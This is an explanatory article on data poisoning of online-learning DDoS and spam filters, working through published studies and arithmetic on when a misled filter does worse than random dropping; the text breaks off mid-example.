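# Data poisoning of online learning filters, and when a poisoned filter does worse than random dropping

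## How filters learn from live traffic, and how to compare them with random dropping

In computer security, a filter is a classifier that decides which incoming requests, packets or messages to accept and which to drop. Mail providers use filters against spam, network operators against intruders, and web services against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many compromised machines send a server so much traffic that ordinary users can't reach it. Many of these filters are online learners, which means they keep updating on data that arrives while they are in use. Some of that data comes from attackers, who can choose what to send. In data poisoning, they send data meant to make the filter learn a worse rule.

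A poisoned filter can become so bad that its operator would do better to drop traffic at random. There is a definite answer to whether a particular filter is this bad, but it depends on comparing the filter with the right random filter, and it is easy to choose the wrong one.

### Why a filter keeps learning

An operator could avoid most poisoning by training a model before any attack and never updating it, but the model would become outdated. Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, list changing user behaviour, service updates and new attack strategies among the reasons network traffic stops resembling the data a detector learned from. Researchers call this concept drift. A shift in innocent traffic alone can cause many false alarms.

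There are further reasons to learn from live traffic during a flood. Tann, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Filtering DDoS Attacks from Unlabeled Network Traffic Data Using Online Deep Learning*, point out that attacks differ a good deal between victims, so a classifier trained on old attacks may not suit the next one. A detector trained only on normal traffic uses no information from the attack itself. The attack traffic is available to learn from, but it is unlabeled, and nobody has time to label it by hand.

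There is decent evidence that updating a filter is the right policy when nobody is trying to exploit the updates. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen replays of real traffic in its original time order, and installing every retrained model never did worse than never adapting. But recorded traffic does not change in response to the filter being tested, so the replays leave out attackers who adapt to it. Zha and colleagues likewise exclude drift caused by an adversary from their threat model, and they warn that some ways of updating without historical data risk poisoning.

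### One turn of the update cycle

The flood filters of Tann and colleagues are a simple example of the cycle. Their system divides the attack into short intervals, for instance of one minute. In each interval it trains on traffic from the previous one, and it must finish before the interval ends. The new model then produces a list of addresses to block, the filter drops requests from those addresses, and the cycle repeats. The filter is therefore always using a rule learned from traffic that is already a minute or two old.

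A filter learns its current rule from a stretch of past traffic called the learning window, whose length is a design choice. *On the Effectiveness of DDoS Attacks on Statistical Filtering* (Li, Chang and Chan, 2005) models a packet filter that keeps each rule for a slot of, say, five minutes, then derives a new one from its learning window. The window may cover a single slot or the whole attack so far. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) distinguishes two ways to update a model: retraining it from scratch on each new batch, and partial fitting, which adjusts the existing weights. Bad data eventually drops out of a sliding window, but with partial fitting its effect can linger in the weights after the data has gone.

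Labelling live traffic is difficult. One of Tann and colleagues' filters first labels everything from normal days as legitimate and everything from the attack period as malicious, although real users are still sending requests during the attack. It trains on these labels, narrows the attack-period traffic to the part that now looks most malicious, and trains again. Other systems use pseudo-labels, which an algorithm assigns in place of a human. *ACORN-IDS* (2026) describes an intrusion detector that assigns them by clustering new traffic with the help of a small clean reference set, and *ADAPT* (2025) uses them to keep malware classifiers current when real labels are scarce. Mistakes in pseudo-labels can compound even without an attacker. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues cite work by Kan and colleagues on a malware detector that got worse as it was retrained on its own unverified pseudo-labels.

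Many systems install an update only after a drift detector, a test for changes in the data distribution, signals that the model should adapt. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues object that this signal shows only that something changed. Checking whether the retrained model is better than the one in service requires a labelled sample. Under attack, that sample would have to be trusted data, meaning data the defender has good reason to think the attacker did not touch.

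In the last step, a flood filter drops requests. Tann and colleagues rank requests by how likely they are to be hostile and set the cut-off so that a predetermined percentage gets through, since some attack traffic is tolerable as long as the server can handle the load. The server's capacity therefore determines the rejection rate, which is the share of all incoming traffic that the filter drops. The filter drops this share even if it can't distinguish attack requests from legitimate ones, so for each attack request it lets through, it drops one more legitimate request.

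### Where the attacker enters

The traffic an attacker sends in one update interval becomes training data for the next. A shifting attacker changes the distribution of its traffic between intervals. For example, it might send long requests for a minute and then switch to short ones. A filter that has learned to associate long requests with attacks will then drop real users' long requests and let the attacker's short ones through.

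An attacker can also act before the flood, while filters are still learning. *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* (2022) considers filters for the servers at the top of the internet's naming system, and notes that a sophisticated adversary could poison several of them during this period. For example, each compromised machine can send sporadic traffic to distort the filter's model of that machine's usual rate. The paper suggests learning over longer periods and from random samples. Flood filters that treat "normal-day" traffic as clean depend on no attacker having poisoned it.

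Poisoning differs from evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that gets past a model without changing it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) distinguishes the two by what the attacker can manipulate, which is training and test data for poisoning but only test data for evasion. Both definitions work well for a model that someone trains once and then deploys. In an online learner, training and deployment alternate every few minutes, and a single hostile packet may both get past the current rule and corrupt the next one.

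Testing a frozen copy of the filter on the same traffic helps distinguish poisoning from evasion. If the frozen copy fails just as badly as the updating filter, evasion explains the failure. Any extra damage to the updating filter comes from learning. The comparison isolates the effect of learning only if both filters start from the same model and drop the same share of traffic, conditions that experiments do not always meet.

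### Counting errors against a random filter

A filter's false acceptance rate, A, is the share of attack traffic that it lets through. Its false rejection rate, R, is the share of legitimate traffic that it drops. The combined error is their sum, A + R, which Li and colleagues call attack effectiveness.

A random filter drops every request with the same probability p. It lets an attack request through with probability 1 − p, so A = 1 − p, and it drops a legitimate request with probability p, so R = p. Therefore A + R = 1 for every value of p and every mixture of traffic.

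If A + R > 1, then R, the rate at which the filter drops legitimate traffic, is higher than 1 − A, the rate at which it drops attack traffic.

When capacity fixes the rejection rate, one can go a step further. Write q for the rejection rate and k for the share of incoming requests that are attacks. Then

$$q = k(1 - A) + (1 - k)R.$$

So q is a weighted average of the two drop rates, and R exceeds q exactly when legitimate traffic has the higher of the two. The right baseline is a random filter that drops as much traffic as the real one, and the real filter does worse than this baseline exactly when R exceeds q.

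For example, a server might receive 1,000 requests, 800 of them attacks and 200 from real users, but be able to handle only 200. The filter then has to drop 800. Random dropping removes 80% of each group, which is 640 attacks and 160 legitimate requests. The table compares random dropping with a badly misled filter, a mediocre one, and one that ignores the quota and drops everything.

| Filter | Attacks dropped | Legitimate dropped | A | R | A + R | Accuracy |
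|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, p = 0.8 | 640 | 160 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 68% |
| Misled | 610 | 190 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 1.19 | 62% |
| Mediocre | 680 | 120 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Drops everything | 800 | 200 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 80% |

The misled filter serves 10 real users where random dropping would have served 40. That gap of 30 is too large to be explained by luck, because the number of legitimate requests among 800 dropped at random from this traffic has a standard deviation of about five. But a sum of 1.02 in a single interval of this size could easily be noise.

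The mediocre filter drops 60% of legitimate traffic but still serves 80 real users, twice as many as random dropping at the same overall rejection rate. A coin toss is the wrong comparison because it would pass about 500 requests to a server that can take 200. Tann and Chang (2021) make this comparison in *Poisoning Online Learning Filters*. They set their deep-learning filters to reject 80% of requests, and described false rejection rates of around 60% as worse than a 50% random guess. By the same reasoning as above, a 60% false rejection rate does not make a filter worse than random dropping that also rejects 80% of requests.

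Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, misleads in a different way. Random dropping is right 68% of the time, so the misled filter's 62% is worse than it looks. Dropping everything is right 80% of the time but serves nobody. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists two relevant errors among the field's common pitfalls: choosing a measure that ignores the constraints of the application, and reading a result without considering how unbalanced the classes are. Once the traffic mix and the rejection rate are fixed, accuracy ranks filters in the same order as A + R. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' model, minimising A + R, minimising the number of wrong decisions and minimising R alone all lead to the same best rule. But accuracy misleads people who compare it across different mixes or rejection rates, or who take 50% as the score to beat.

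The combined error needs careful interpretation because its maximum can be low. With 800 attacks and room for 200 requests, the worst possible filter admits only attacks, and its combined error is just 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Li and colleagues simulated a flood at ten times the normal traffic, with room for twice the normal traffic, so the combined error could range only from 0.1 to 1.2. In that setting, a value of 1.2, though only slightly above 1, means that no legitimate packet gets through.

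Spam filters and many intrusion detectors have no quota to fill, so they can instead be compared with a random filter that has the same R. A random filter that loses that share of legitimate messages would let through 1 − R of the hostile ones, and the real filter should let through fewer. The threshold is still A + R = 1. However, A and R can now vary independently, and weighing them equally may not suit an operator who minds losing one legitimate message far more than receiving one piece of spam.

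A filter's two error rates add up to more than 1 when it accepts attack traffic more readily than the average legitimate request. If attack traffic had exactly the same statistical make-up as legitimate traffic, any rule based on content would drop both at the same rate, and the sum would be 1. But if a fixed rule accepts some kinds of request more readily than others, an attacker who knows the rule can send only the kind it accepts most often. Li and colleagues found just one rule that prevents this, which accepts everything found in normal traffic with one constant probability and rejects the rest, and they thought it unlikely in practice. They concluded that a filter has to hide its rule from attackers to avoid doing worse than random dropping. A sum above 1 does not prove poisoning, since an attacker who knows the rule can produce one against a filter that doesn't learn.

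### What the attacker knows and controls

Results therefore depend heavily on what the attacker knows, and studies differ widely in how much knowledge they assume. NIST classes attacks as white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box when it has minimal knowledge or none, and gray-box when it has something in between. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) assumes the attacker knows the trained model precisely at every moment of the attack. Tann and Chang assume an attacker who does not know the filter's features, its update interval or its data. The stronger assumption is useful for testing defences, because a defence that survives such an attacker should survive weaker ones too. An attack that works with almost no knowledge is better evidence of how worried an operator should be.

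The attacker's share of the data varies just as much. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, assume an attacker who sees the entire data stream in advance but can alter at most K examples, a small fraction of it. In a flood, an attacker who sends ten times the normal traffic supplies about 91% of the traffic the filter receives, so a guarantee that holds only for a small poisoned fraction is of little use.

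NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker cannot choose the labels of its poisoned samples. Poisoning a flood filter that labels all attack-period traffic as hostile fits this definition. The filter labels the attacker's own requests correctly, so the harm comes from which hostile examples it trains on. If a model assigns pseudo-labels, the attacker may also influence the labels by choosing inputs that the model is likely to misclassify.

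Each update builds on the last, so the same bad example can do more damage at one point in the stream than at another. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish an attacker who cares only about the final model from one who wants to maximise the total error of all the models along the way. A flood filter faces something like the second kind, since users need the server throughout the attack. A shifting attacker also wants to know when the filter updates. Tann and Chang list needing a reasonable estimate of the update interval as a limitation of their method, whereas Li and colleagues argue that their attack remains effective when the attacker's switches and the filter's slots are somewhat misaligned.

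Finally, the attacker may get feedback. If a server completes the opening handshake of a connection, the attacker knows the packet got through, and a web server that refuses a request usually returns a status code indicating the refusal. The attacker can use these replies to learn when the rule changes and which kinds of traffic it currently accepts. Tann and Chang assume that the attacker can send only a limited number of such probes before the filter blocks its address. That limit matters less to an attacker who controls thousands of machines, each with its own address.

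## The 2005 packet filter and the attacker who keeps changing

The flood filter that Li and colleagues studied in 2005 is simple enough for a reader to work out its mistakes by hand. It derives its rule from a profile of normal traffic from before the attack and an estimate of the attack traffic based on the attack itself. The attacker therefore has a good deal of control over the estimate.

### Ranking packets by a ratio

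The filter examines packet headers, which carry values such as the packet's length, its protocol, its port number and the network it came from. Write s for one combination of these values, n(s) for the share of normal packets that have it, and a(s) for the estimated share of attack packets that have it. For each combination, the filter calculates

$$\frac{a(s)}{n(s)}.$$

It sorts the combinations by this ratio and drops packets from the top of the list until the remaining traffic fits the link to the server. It usually drops the combination at the boundary only part of the time.

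Dropping everything with combination s removes a share a(s) of the attack traffic and a share n(s) of the legitimate traffic. The ratio a(s)/n(s) is therefore the attack traffic removed per unit of legitimate traffic lost, and a filter that has to drop a fixed amount should start with the combinations that have the highest ratio. If the estimate of the attack is correct, no other rule that lets the same amount of traffic through has a lower combined error.

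Researchers were actively proposing filters of this kind at the time. Li and colleagues note that their rule resembles the one in *PacketScore* (Kim, Lau and colleagues, 2004), which scores each packet by how legitimate its header values look and adjusts the cut-off to the load on the system. *Transient performance of PacketScore for blocking DDoS attacks* (Chuah, Lau and colleagues, 2004) describes that system as characterising the attack while it is under way, and an attacker who keeps changing the attack exploits this step.

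In Li and colleagues' simulated floods, there are 1,000 attack packets for every 100 legitimate ones, and room for 200 in total, so

$$200 = 1000A + 100(1 - R), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad A + R = 0.1 + 1.1R.$$

This makes their results easier to read, because R alone determines the combined error. Random dropping loses about 82% of legitimate packets in this setting, so a filter does worse than random only if it loses more than that.

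A wrong estimate can do a lot of damage even if neither side changes its behaviour. In one test, the filter used an estimate in which attackers stick to common header values. The simulated attacker instead picked values uniformly at random, a cruder approach, and the filter dropped almost half of the legitimate packets. This happened because most of the attacker's odd combinations did not appear in the estimate, so their ratio was zero and they went to the bottom of the list, below the common combinations that real users were sending.

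A uniform estimate avoids this problem. It gives every combination the same probability, so the ratio is highest for whatever is rarest in normal traffic, and the filter drops those packets first. When the attacker imitated real traffic, a filter with a uniform estimate dropped only about 7% of legitimate packets, and its combined error was 0.17. An estimate that exactly matched that attack would have given a combined error of 0.10, about the lowest possible.

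### An attack sent in pieces

An adaptive filter should close that gap by learning from the attack. Li and colleagues' erratic attacker prevents this by revealing the attack slowly. It starts with a distribution that would work well against a filter that never learns, divides it into pieces that share no header combinations, and sends one piece per slot. A slot is the few minutes for which the filter keeps one rule. After each slot, the filter has accurately learned a piece that the attacker no longer sends.

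Suppose all requests are either long or short. In each interval, 50 long and 50 short requests come from real users, and the server can handle 200 requests. The attacker sends 1,000 long requests in the first interval and 1,000 short ones in the second. In the second interval, a filter that learns from the previous one estimates that all attack requests are long. The ratio is 2 for long requests and 0 for short ones, so the filter drops every long request, all of which now come from real users. That leaves 1,050 short requests for 200 places. The filter can't tell the real users' short requests from the attacker's, so it accepts 19% of them, including about 9.5 from real users.

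| Filter in the second interval | Real users' requests served | A | R | A + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dropping | 18.2 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Estimate from the first interval | 9.5 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Correct estimate of the second interval | 57.1 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.57 |

The filter serves about half as many real users as random dropping would, because the data it learned from was accurate but one interval old.

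If the attacker now returns to long requests, a filter with a one-interval memory makes the same mistake in reverse, and keeps making it for as long as the attacker alternates. A filter with a two-interval memory estimates that the attack is half long requests and half short. In this example normal traffic has the same mix, so both ratios are equal and the filter can do no better than drop requests at random. The longer memory therefore brings it back up to 18 users, but no higher.

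But a long memory can make things worse before it helps. Suppose there are ten types of request instead of two, each making up a tenth of normal traffic, and the attacker sends a different type in each interval. By the tenth interval, a filter that uses the entire history has learned to associate the first nine types with the attack. It drops all nine, including 90 of the 100 legitimate requests, and fills its 200 places from the tenth type. Only about two real users get through, and the combined error is 1.18, close to the maximum of 1.2. A filter that uses only the ninth interval would drop one type outright and pick at random from the other nine, which would serve about 16 users. This is why Li and colleagues warn that using the entire history can be disastrous in the short term. It becomes useful only once the attacker has run out of new types to send.

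### How much history the filter needs

Li and colleagues simulated attacks using two recordings of real internet traffic. The filter derived its normal profile from a 15-minute recording of about 8.6 million packets, made on a trans-Pacific line in 2004. The attacker never saw that recording and instead imitated a 10-minute recording of about 2.5 million packets, made at a router in Indianapolis in 2002. Each attack lasted 40 slots, and the learning window ranged from 0 slots (no adaptation) to 40.

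The attacker cut the distribution of each header value into ten pieces and picked one piece per value at random in every slot. This is milder than the theoretical attack because pieces could recur by chance and different pieces could overlap. For example, if 95% of packets use TCP, nine of the ten protocol pieces consist entirely of TCP packets.

Even so, adapting usually made the filter worse. With a window of one slot, the filter lost as much as 35% of legitimate packets on average, for a combined error of about 0.49. The combined error averaged 0.33 with a window of five slots and about 0.3 with ten. The adaptive filter beat one that never adapted only when the window was longer than about 20 slots.

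The figure of 20 makes sense given how the attacker chose its pieces. When it picks one of ten at random in each slot, any particular piece has a 59% chance of being absent from the last five slots, 35% from the last ten, and 12% from the last 20. A short window therefore nearly always lacks some piece that the attacker is about to send. Li and colleagues also cut the distribution into 5 or 20 pieces, and found that with more pieces the filter took longer to learn and did worse than a static one during that time.

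The static filter serves as the frozen copy here. Sending the attack in pieces gains nothing against it on average, because the pieces add up to the original distribution. The extra errors of a filter with a short window therefore come from learning. An operator deciding whether to let a filter learn needs to compare an adaptive filter with a static one facing the same attacker. Tann and Chang later summarised the result accurately, but they compared attackers instead, saying that adaptive filters do much worse against a changing attacker than against an unchanging one.

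A filter can do worse than a static filter and still do much better than random dropping. With a five-slot window, the filter has an average combined error of 0.33 and loses about 20% of legitimate packets, while random dropping would lose 82%. In some slots, though, its combined error went above 1, so random dropping would have served users better for those few minutes. At most about a quarter of the slots can have exceeded 1, because the combined error can hardly fall below 0.1 and the average was 0.33.

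With a 40-slot window, the filter's performance fluctuated at first, became steadier after about ten slots, and reached the best achievable level after about 20. If a slot lasts five minutes, 20 slots take an hour and forty minutes. Li and colleagues say that most automated defences are meant to cover the first few hours of an attack, before a human expert can respond, so the learning period would use up much of the time the filter is needed.

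The potential gain from learning was also small in this setting. No window length brought the average share of lost legitimate packets below 5%, and the filter that never adapted lost only about 7%. But this depends on the static filter starting with a good guess. A filter that starts with the estimate that lost almost half of legitimate packets has much more to gain from learning, even from an attacker trying to mislead it.

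### Blending the estimate with a uniform one

Li and colleagues' remedy is to mix the learned attack distribution with a uniform one and rank packets by the result, so that the filter doesn't rely entirely on what it has just learned. They report simulations with an even mix.

In the example with long and short requests, blending changes the estimate from 100% long to 75% long, and the ratios from 2 and 0 to 1.5 and 0.5. Long requests still have the higher ratio, so the filter drops the same requests as before. The filter's choice depends only on the order of the ratios, so blending helps only if it changes that order.

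It can change the order when packets carry a second clue. Suppose that 90 of the 100 legitimate requests come from familiar networks, split evenly between long and short, but only 100 of the 1,000 attack requests do. The uniform distribution also puts 10% of traffic in familiar networks, because most networks are unfamiliar to the server. As before, the attacker has just switched from long requests to short ones.

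Without blending, every short request has a ratio of zero whether or not its network is familiar, so the filter does not use that clue and still serves 9.5 real users. With blending, short requests from unfamiliar networks make up 22.5% of the estimated attack but 5% of normal traffic, which gives a ratio of 4.5. Long requests from familiar networks have a ratio of 0.17. The filter therefore drops requests from unfamiliar networks first and serves about 90 real users.

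So for traffic that does not resemble the recent attack, a blended filter ranks packets in the same order as a filter with a uniform estimate, and drops whatever is rare in normal traffic. In the simulations, blending greatly reduced both the average combined error and the variation between slots at short window lengths.

But a blended filter still did worse than a static one for at least the first ten slots. The example shows how this can happen if the server can handle only 150 requests. The blended filter would then have to drop some requests from familiar networks, and it would choose long ones, all of which now come from real users. It would serve 50 of them, compared with 71 for a filter that had kept its uniform estimate throughout.

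The other drawback appears late in the attack. An unblended filter with a long window eventually learns the attacker's whole distribution and settles at the best achievable performance. The blended estimate never becomes fully accurate, and Li and colleagues found that its combined error could still rise sharply after a long learning period. They considered the long-run loss in average performance small, but an operator who worries about brief outages might care more about these jumps. The attacker in these runs used the same method as before and did not try to exploit the blending, so the results are weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against someone who knew about it.

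### When the attacker knows or discovers the rule

A little algebra shows why an attacker who knows the filter's rule can usually make it do worse than random dropping. Write D(s) for the probability that the filter accepts a packet with combination s. The share of legitimate traffic it accepts, 1 − R, is the average of D(s) over normal traffic. Unless D(s) is the same for everything in normal traffic, some combination s* has an acceptance probability above this average. An attacker who sends only packets with that combination gets

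$$A = D(s^*) > 1 - R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A + R > 1.$$

Rate control doesn't necessarily help. If the filter responds to the extra traffic by multiplying all its acceptance probabilities by the same constant, the probability for s* is still above the average. The filter could instead drop s* altogether, but that changes its rule, and the attacker can then look for the next best combination.

Treating all normal traffic alike would escape the argument, but the filter could then no longer favour common packets over rare ones, which is the purpose of the ratio. That leaves secrecy, which is harder for a filter that learns. The erratic attacker has never seen the rule, but it knows what it sent in the last slot, and therefore roughly what the filter has just learned to drop. (The argument above concerns a single fixed rule. Proofs about the errors an attacker can force on a learner came from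 work on worm signatures.)

An attacker can learn the rest from the server's replies. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who could see which of its packets got through and concentrated its traffic on those kinds each round. The filter's rate control kept tightening in response, which removed some of those kinds but left the ones most like normal traffic. After five rounds, R was close to 1 and A close to 0.2. Attack packets then filled almost the whole link, and the combined error was near its maximum of 1.2.

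This is the paper's clearest case of a filter doing worse than random dropping, but it probably isn't a case of poisoning. In this test the filter worked from a uniform estimate of the attack, and Li and colleagues describe no learning beyond the adjustments for rate control. The attacker found weak points in the filter's rule without corrupting it. As protection, they suggest making the filter so accurate from the start that few attack packets get through for the attacker to learn from, but they admit that this is very difficult. They think knowledge of the applications behind the traffic, in addition to packet headers, might help.

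### What the simulations assume

The simulated filter knows the exact distribution that the attacker used in every past slot, whereas a real filter has to infer it from unlabeled traffic. This exact knowledge mostly helps the simulated filter, and it rules out poor measurement as the reason for its failures. But it may also have made the unblended filter easier to mislead. Li and colleagues found that deliberately adding error to the estimate improved average performance with short windows, so a filter with noisier measurements might have overreacted less.

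The filter can also adjust its rule instantly to hit the target rate, and the analysis assumes that the attacker switches pieces exactly when the filter changes its rule. In the feedback test, the attacker picks source networks uniformly at random and still sees the server's replies, which might not be possible in practice. Replies go to the address a packet claims to come from, so a real attacker would need machines in all those networks and could not just forge the addresses.

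Finally, the combined error counts all packets equally, although Li and colleagues point out that losing the packet that opens a connection is much more disruptive than losing one from the middle of a download. A filter that loses 20% of legitimate packets might therefore fail many more than 20% of users. Random dropping has the same problem, so this does not obviously favour either side of the comparison, but a low combined error does not guarantee usable service.

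### Slower filters, faster filters and real attacks

The simulations suggest that a filter should learn slowly, and some later designs do. The filters in *Defending Root DNS Servers Against DDoS Using Layered Defenses* learn their parameters over two hours, and one of them then refreshes its entries every 20 minutes. That system also runs several filters in layers so that one may stop an attacker who has misled another. The deep-learning flood filters of Tann and colleagues instead update from the most recent interval.

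Li and colleagues describe adaptive filters as vulnerable if they can't adapt much faster than the attacker, which leaves room for the opposite approach of updating the filter faster. In the example with long and short requests, the filter serves 57 users when its estimate is up to date and 9.5 when it is stale. A filter that updated ten times for every switch by the attacker would be stale only a tenth of the time, and would serve about 52 on average. The attacker could switch faster too, but thousands of machines are hard to coordinate at very short intervals. If the attacker switches much faster than the filter updates, all the pieces of the attack appear between one update and the next, and the filter learns the whole distribution at once.

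*Aggregate-based Congestion Control for Pulse-wave DDoS Defense* (Gran Alcoz, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2022) presents ACC-Turbo, a fast defence of this kind built into programmable network switches. It targets pulse-wave attacks, which are short, intense bursts of traffic. According to APNIC's *ACC-Turbo mitigates pulse-wave DDoS attacks using programmable switches* (2022), the system clusters traffic as it arrives and gives suspicious clusters lower priority, so it drops packets only when the network is congested. A mistaken judgement therefore does no harm while there is spare capacity. A flood at ten times the normal rate leaves no spare capacity, and giving real users' requests low priority would then have much the same effect as dropping them.

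It isn't clear how often real attackers change their traffic to mislead a filter. Gran Alcoz and colleagues say that pulse-wave attackers continuously adapt the kind of attack they use. In *DDoS on Repeat*, Kopp and Hohlfeld (2025) looked for pulse-wave attacks in four months of 2023 traffic at a major internet exchange, and classified 27% of all observed attacks as pulse-wave. That figure counts each of 2,870 bursts as an attack, but the bursts belonged to 102 events, and counting each event once would reduce the share to about 1%. More than 80% of the traffic in these attacks used one protocol, DNS, so there is little sign that the attackers kept changing their methods. But Kopp and Hohlfeld searched for repeated bursts of the same type against the same target, so they could have missed attackers who switched types between bursts.

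## Two deep-learning filters and the shifting traffic that misled them

The flood filters that Tann and colleagues proposed in 2020, and presented at the AsiaCCS security conference in 2021, rank traffic by nearly the same ratio as the 2005 packet filter, but they apply it to a whole visit to a website rather than to each packet's header. A visit starts with a request for the landing page and continues with whatever the visitor requests next. Each request in a flood of web requests may look harmless by itself, so the sequence can reveal more than any single request.

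### N-over-D

The filter called N-over-D consists of two neural networks with similar designs. N trains on normal-day traffic before the attack. D trains on traffic that arrives during the attack, which mixes the attacker's requests with those of real users. Each network reads a sequence one step at a time and predicts the next step from the steps before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole sequence x:

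$$P(x) = P(x_1)\,P(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots P(x_T \mid x_1,\dots,x_{T-1}).$$

Each step has eight features, including the request's length and protocol. Two more features hardly change during a visit, so the filter looks them up in a frequency table and multiplies the total by the result.

If N gives a sequence the probability $P_n(x)$ and D gives it $P_d(x)$, its score is

$$\log\frac{P_n(x)}{P_d(x)}.$$

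A high score means the sequence is more typical of normal days than of the attack. Each minute, the filter drops the lowest-scoring traffic until it reaches its rejection rate.

To see why this ratio makes sense, suppose that attackers send a share α of the traffic during the attack, and that real users behave as they do on normal days. The probability that a sequence x comes from an attacker is then

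$$1 - (1-\alpha)\frac{P_n(x)}{P_d(x)}.$$

Tann and colleagues print a slightly different expression, which would be exact if D described attack traffic alone:

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_n(x)}{P_d(x)}}.$$

Both expressions fall as the ratio rises, so they rank requests identically, and the filter can compute that ranking without α. Given perfect estimates and the same features, N-over-D would also drop requests in the same order as the 2005 filter.

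Tann and colleagues acknowledge that the networks' outputs only approximate probabilities, and that dividing one by the other can distort the estimates further. N and D also train almost independently, so if N overestimates the probability of a combination of features that is rare on normal days, it can't correct the error when that combination suddenly floods in. Their only connection is that D, to save time, starts with N's embedding, the layer that turns raw features into a compact list of numbers.

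### The iterative classifier

Tann and colleagues' other filter, the iterative classifier, learns from both periods together in a single network. It first trains on the crude labels described earlier. It then keeps the 40% of attack-period traffic that looks most like an attack as its new set of attack examples and trains again.

The loss function, which measures how far the classifier is from its training goal, has three parts. The first penalises the classifier for rating normal-day requests as hostile. The second takes the attack-period requests that the classifier ranks most hostile, up to the estimated attack share α, and penalises it for rating them as legitimate. The third penalises it for rating the rest of the attack-period requests as hostile. Each part is an average over its own group of requests, so a large flood doesn't outweigh the normal-day examples.

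The estimate of α therefore matters here, unlike in N-over-D. Tann and colleagues used 0.6 as standard and warned that other attacks may need a different value. If 800 of 1,000 attack-period requests are hostile and α is set to 0.6, the loss counts 400 as legitimate. At least 200 of those are attacks, even if the classifier ranks every request perfectly.

The two filters are more closely related than they look. Given equal amounts of normal-day and attack-period traffic, an ideal classifier trained on the initial labels would rate a sequence as hostile with probability

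$$\frac{P_d(x)}{P_d(x)+P_n(x)},$$

which puts requests in the same order as N-over-D's ratio. Any stretch of attack traffic that misleads the ratio would therefore mislead the first round of the iterative classifier too.

### Results on attacks that did not shift

Tann and colleagues tested the filters on three recorded attacks. Two come from CICIDS2017, a synthetic dataset from the University of New Brunswick, and are named after the flooding tools HULK and LOIC. The third is a real attack from August 2007, recorded by the internet research centre CAIDA. The filters updated every minute at a nominal rejection rate of 50%. The table gives their combined errors, calculated from the published rates, and those of N alone, which never learns from the attack. Random dropping would have a combined error of 1.

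| Attack | N alone | N-over-D | Iterative classifier | Lowest possible at 50% rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULK | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| LOIC | 1.35 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| CAIDA 2007 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Learning from the attack helped a great deal in all three cases. On the CAIDA attack, N-over-D was right only 69% of the time, but the maximum possible was 70%, because four-fifths of the test traffic was hostile and the filter could drop only half of all traffic.

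Against LOIC, N alone dropped 70% of legitimate requests, where random dropping would have lost 50%, even though no attacker had tampered with its training data. So a filter that does not learn from an attack can also do worse than random dropping. N may have done badly here because a flooding tool sends repetitive requests, which are easier to predict than a person's.

The comparison between N-over-D and the iterative classifier is less reliable. On HULK and LOIC, the iterative classifier's published accuracy, precision and error rates are consistent only if about 27% of the test requests were attacks, but Tann and colleagues list 61% and 56% for these test sets. The same figures imply that the iterative classifier dropped only 20% to 24% of requests. These results don't show which filter is better at a given rejection rate.

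Tann and colleagues also varied the update interval on the LOIC attack. N-over-D performed almost the same with intervals of one, two, five and ten minutes. The iterative classifier caught 65% of attack requests at one-minute intervals and 83% at ten minutes. When an attack stays the same, a longer interval mainly gives the filter more data to learn from. These tests could not show how well either filter handles a changing attack.

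### What MimicShift does

Tann and Chang built MimicShift to produce such a changing attack. It imitates the details of recorded traffic while letting the attacker control how common each type of request is from one minute to the next.

A network called the mimic first learns how one chosen feature, such as request length, varies over a recorded visit. A generator learns to produce requests that match a given series of lengths. It trains against a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated requests from recorded ones, so the generated requests become harder to distinguish. Together, the generator and discriminator form a generative adversarial network. MimicShift controls the mix of request types with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next type depends only on the current one. Changing the chain changes the mix without retraining the networks.

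MimicShift chooses what to send without using any information about the filter. Tann and Chang prepared three mixes for each attack and picked one at random for each interval, so there was a two-in-three chance that the next mix would differ from the one the filter had just learned from. A more informed attacker would never repeat a mix, so in this respect the test was easier on the filters than it could have been.

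### The design of the test

In the MimicShift study, first released in 2021 and revised in January 2022, Tann and Chang based their attacks on the same three recordings and again updated the filters every minute. They raised the rejection rate to 80%. One version of the attacker has the victim's normal traffic and imitates it, while the other has only a recording of a single type of attack.

N alone serves as a frozen model for comparison, since the attack cannot change it. They also trained versions of both filters on all the normal and attack data at once. This would be impossible during a real attack, when some of that traffic hasn't arrived yet, but it tests whether a lack of up-to-date data explains the failures. If so, the all-data versions should do much better.

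The study has no run in which MimicShift generates traffic with a constant mix. Tann and Chang compare their shifting attacks with the earlier results on the original recordings. In the shifting tests, the attack traffic was generated rather than recorded, its mix changed over time, and the rejection rate was 80% rather than 50%. Any of these differences could raise the share of legitimate requests that a filter drops, so the increase in errors can't be attributed to shifting alone.

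### How the ratio loses its information

If the attacker copies normal traffic perfectly, $P_d$ equals $P_n$ for every sequence, so all the scores are zero and N-over-D can do no better than random dropping. The ratio can't distinguish attack traffic from normal traffic, but it doesn't give attack traffic better scores either.

An outdated D can do that. Suppose that 70% of normal visits involve browsing, 28% involve searching and 2% involve something odd. The server receives 1,000 requests a minute, 800 of them attacks, and has to drop 800. In the first minute the attacker only searches, and in the second it sends only odd requests. After the first minute, a perfectly accurate D would give these probabilities:

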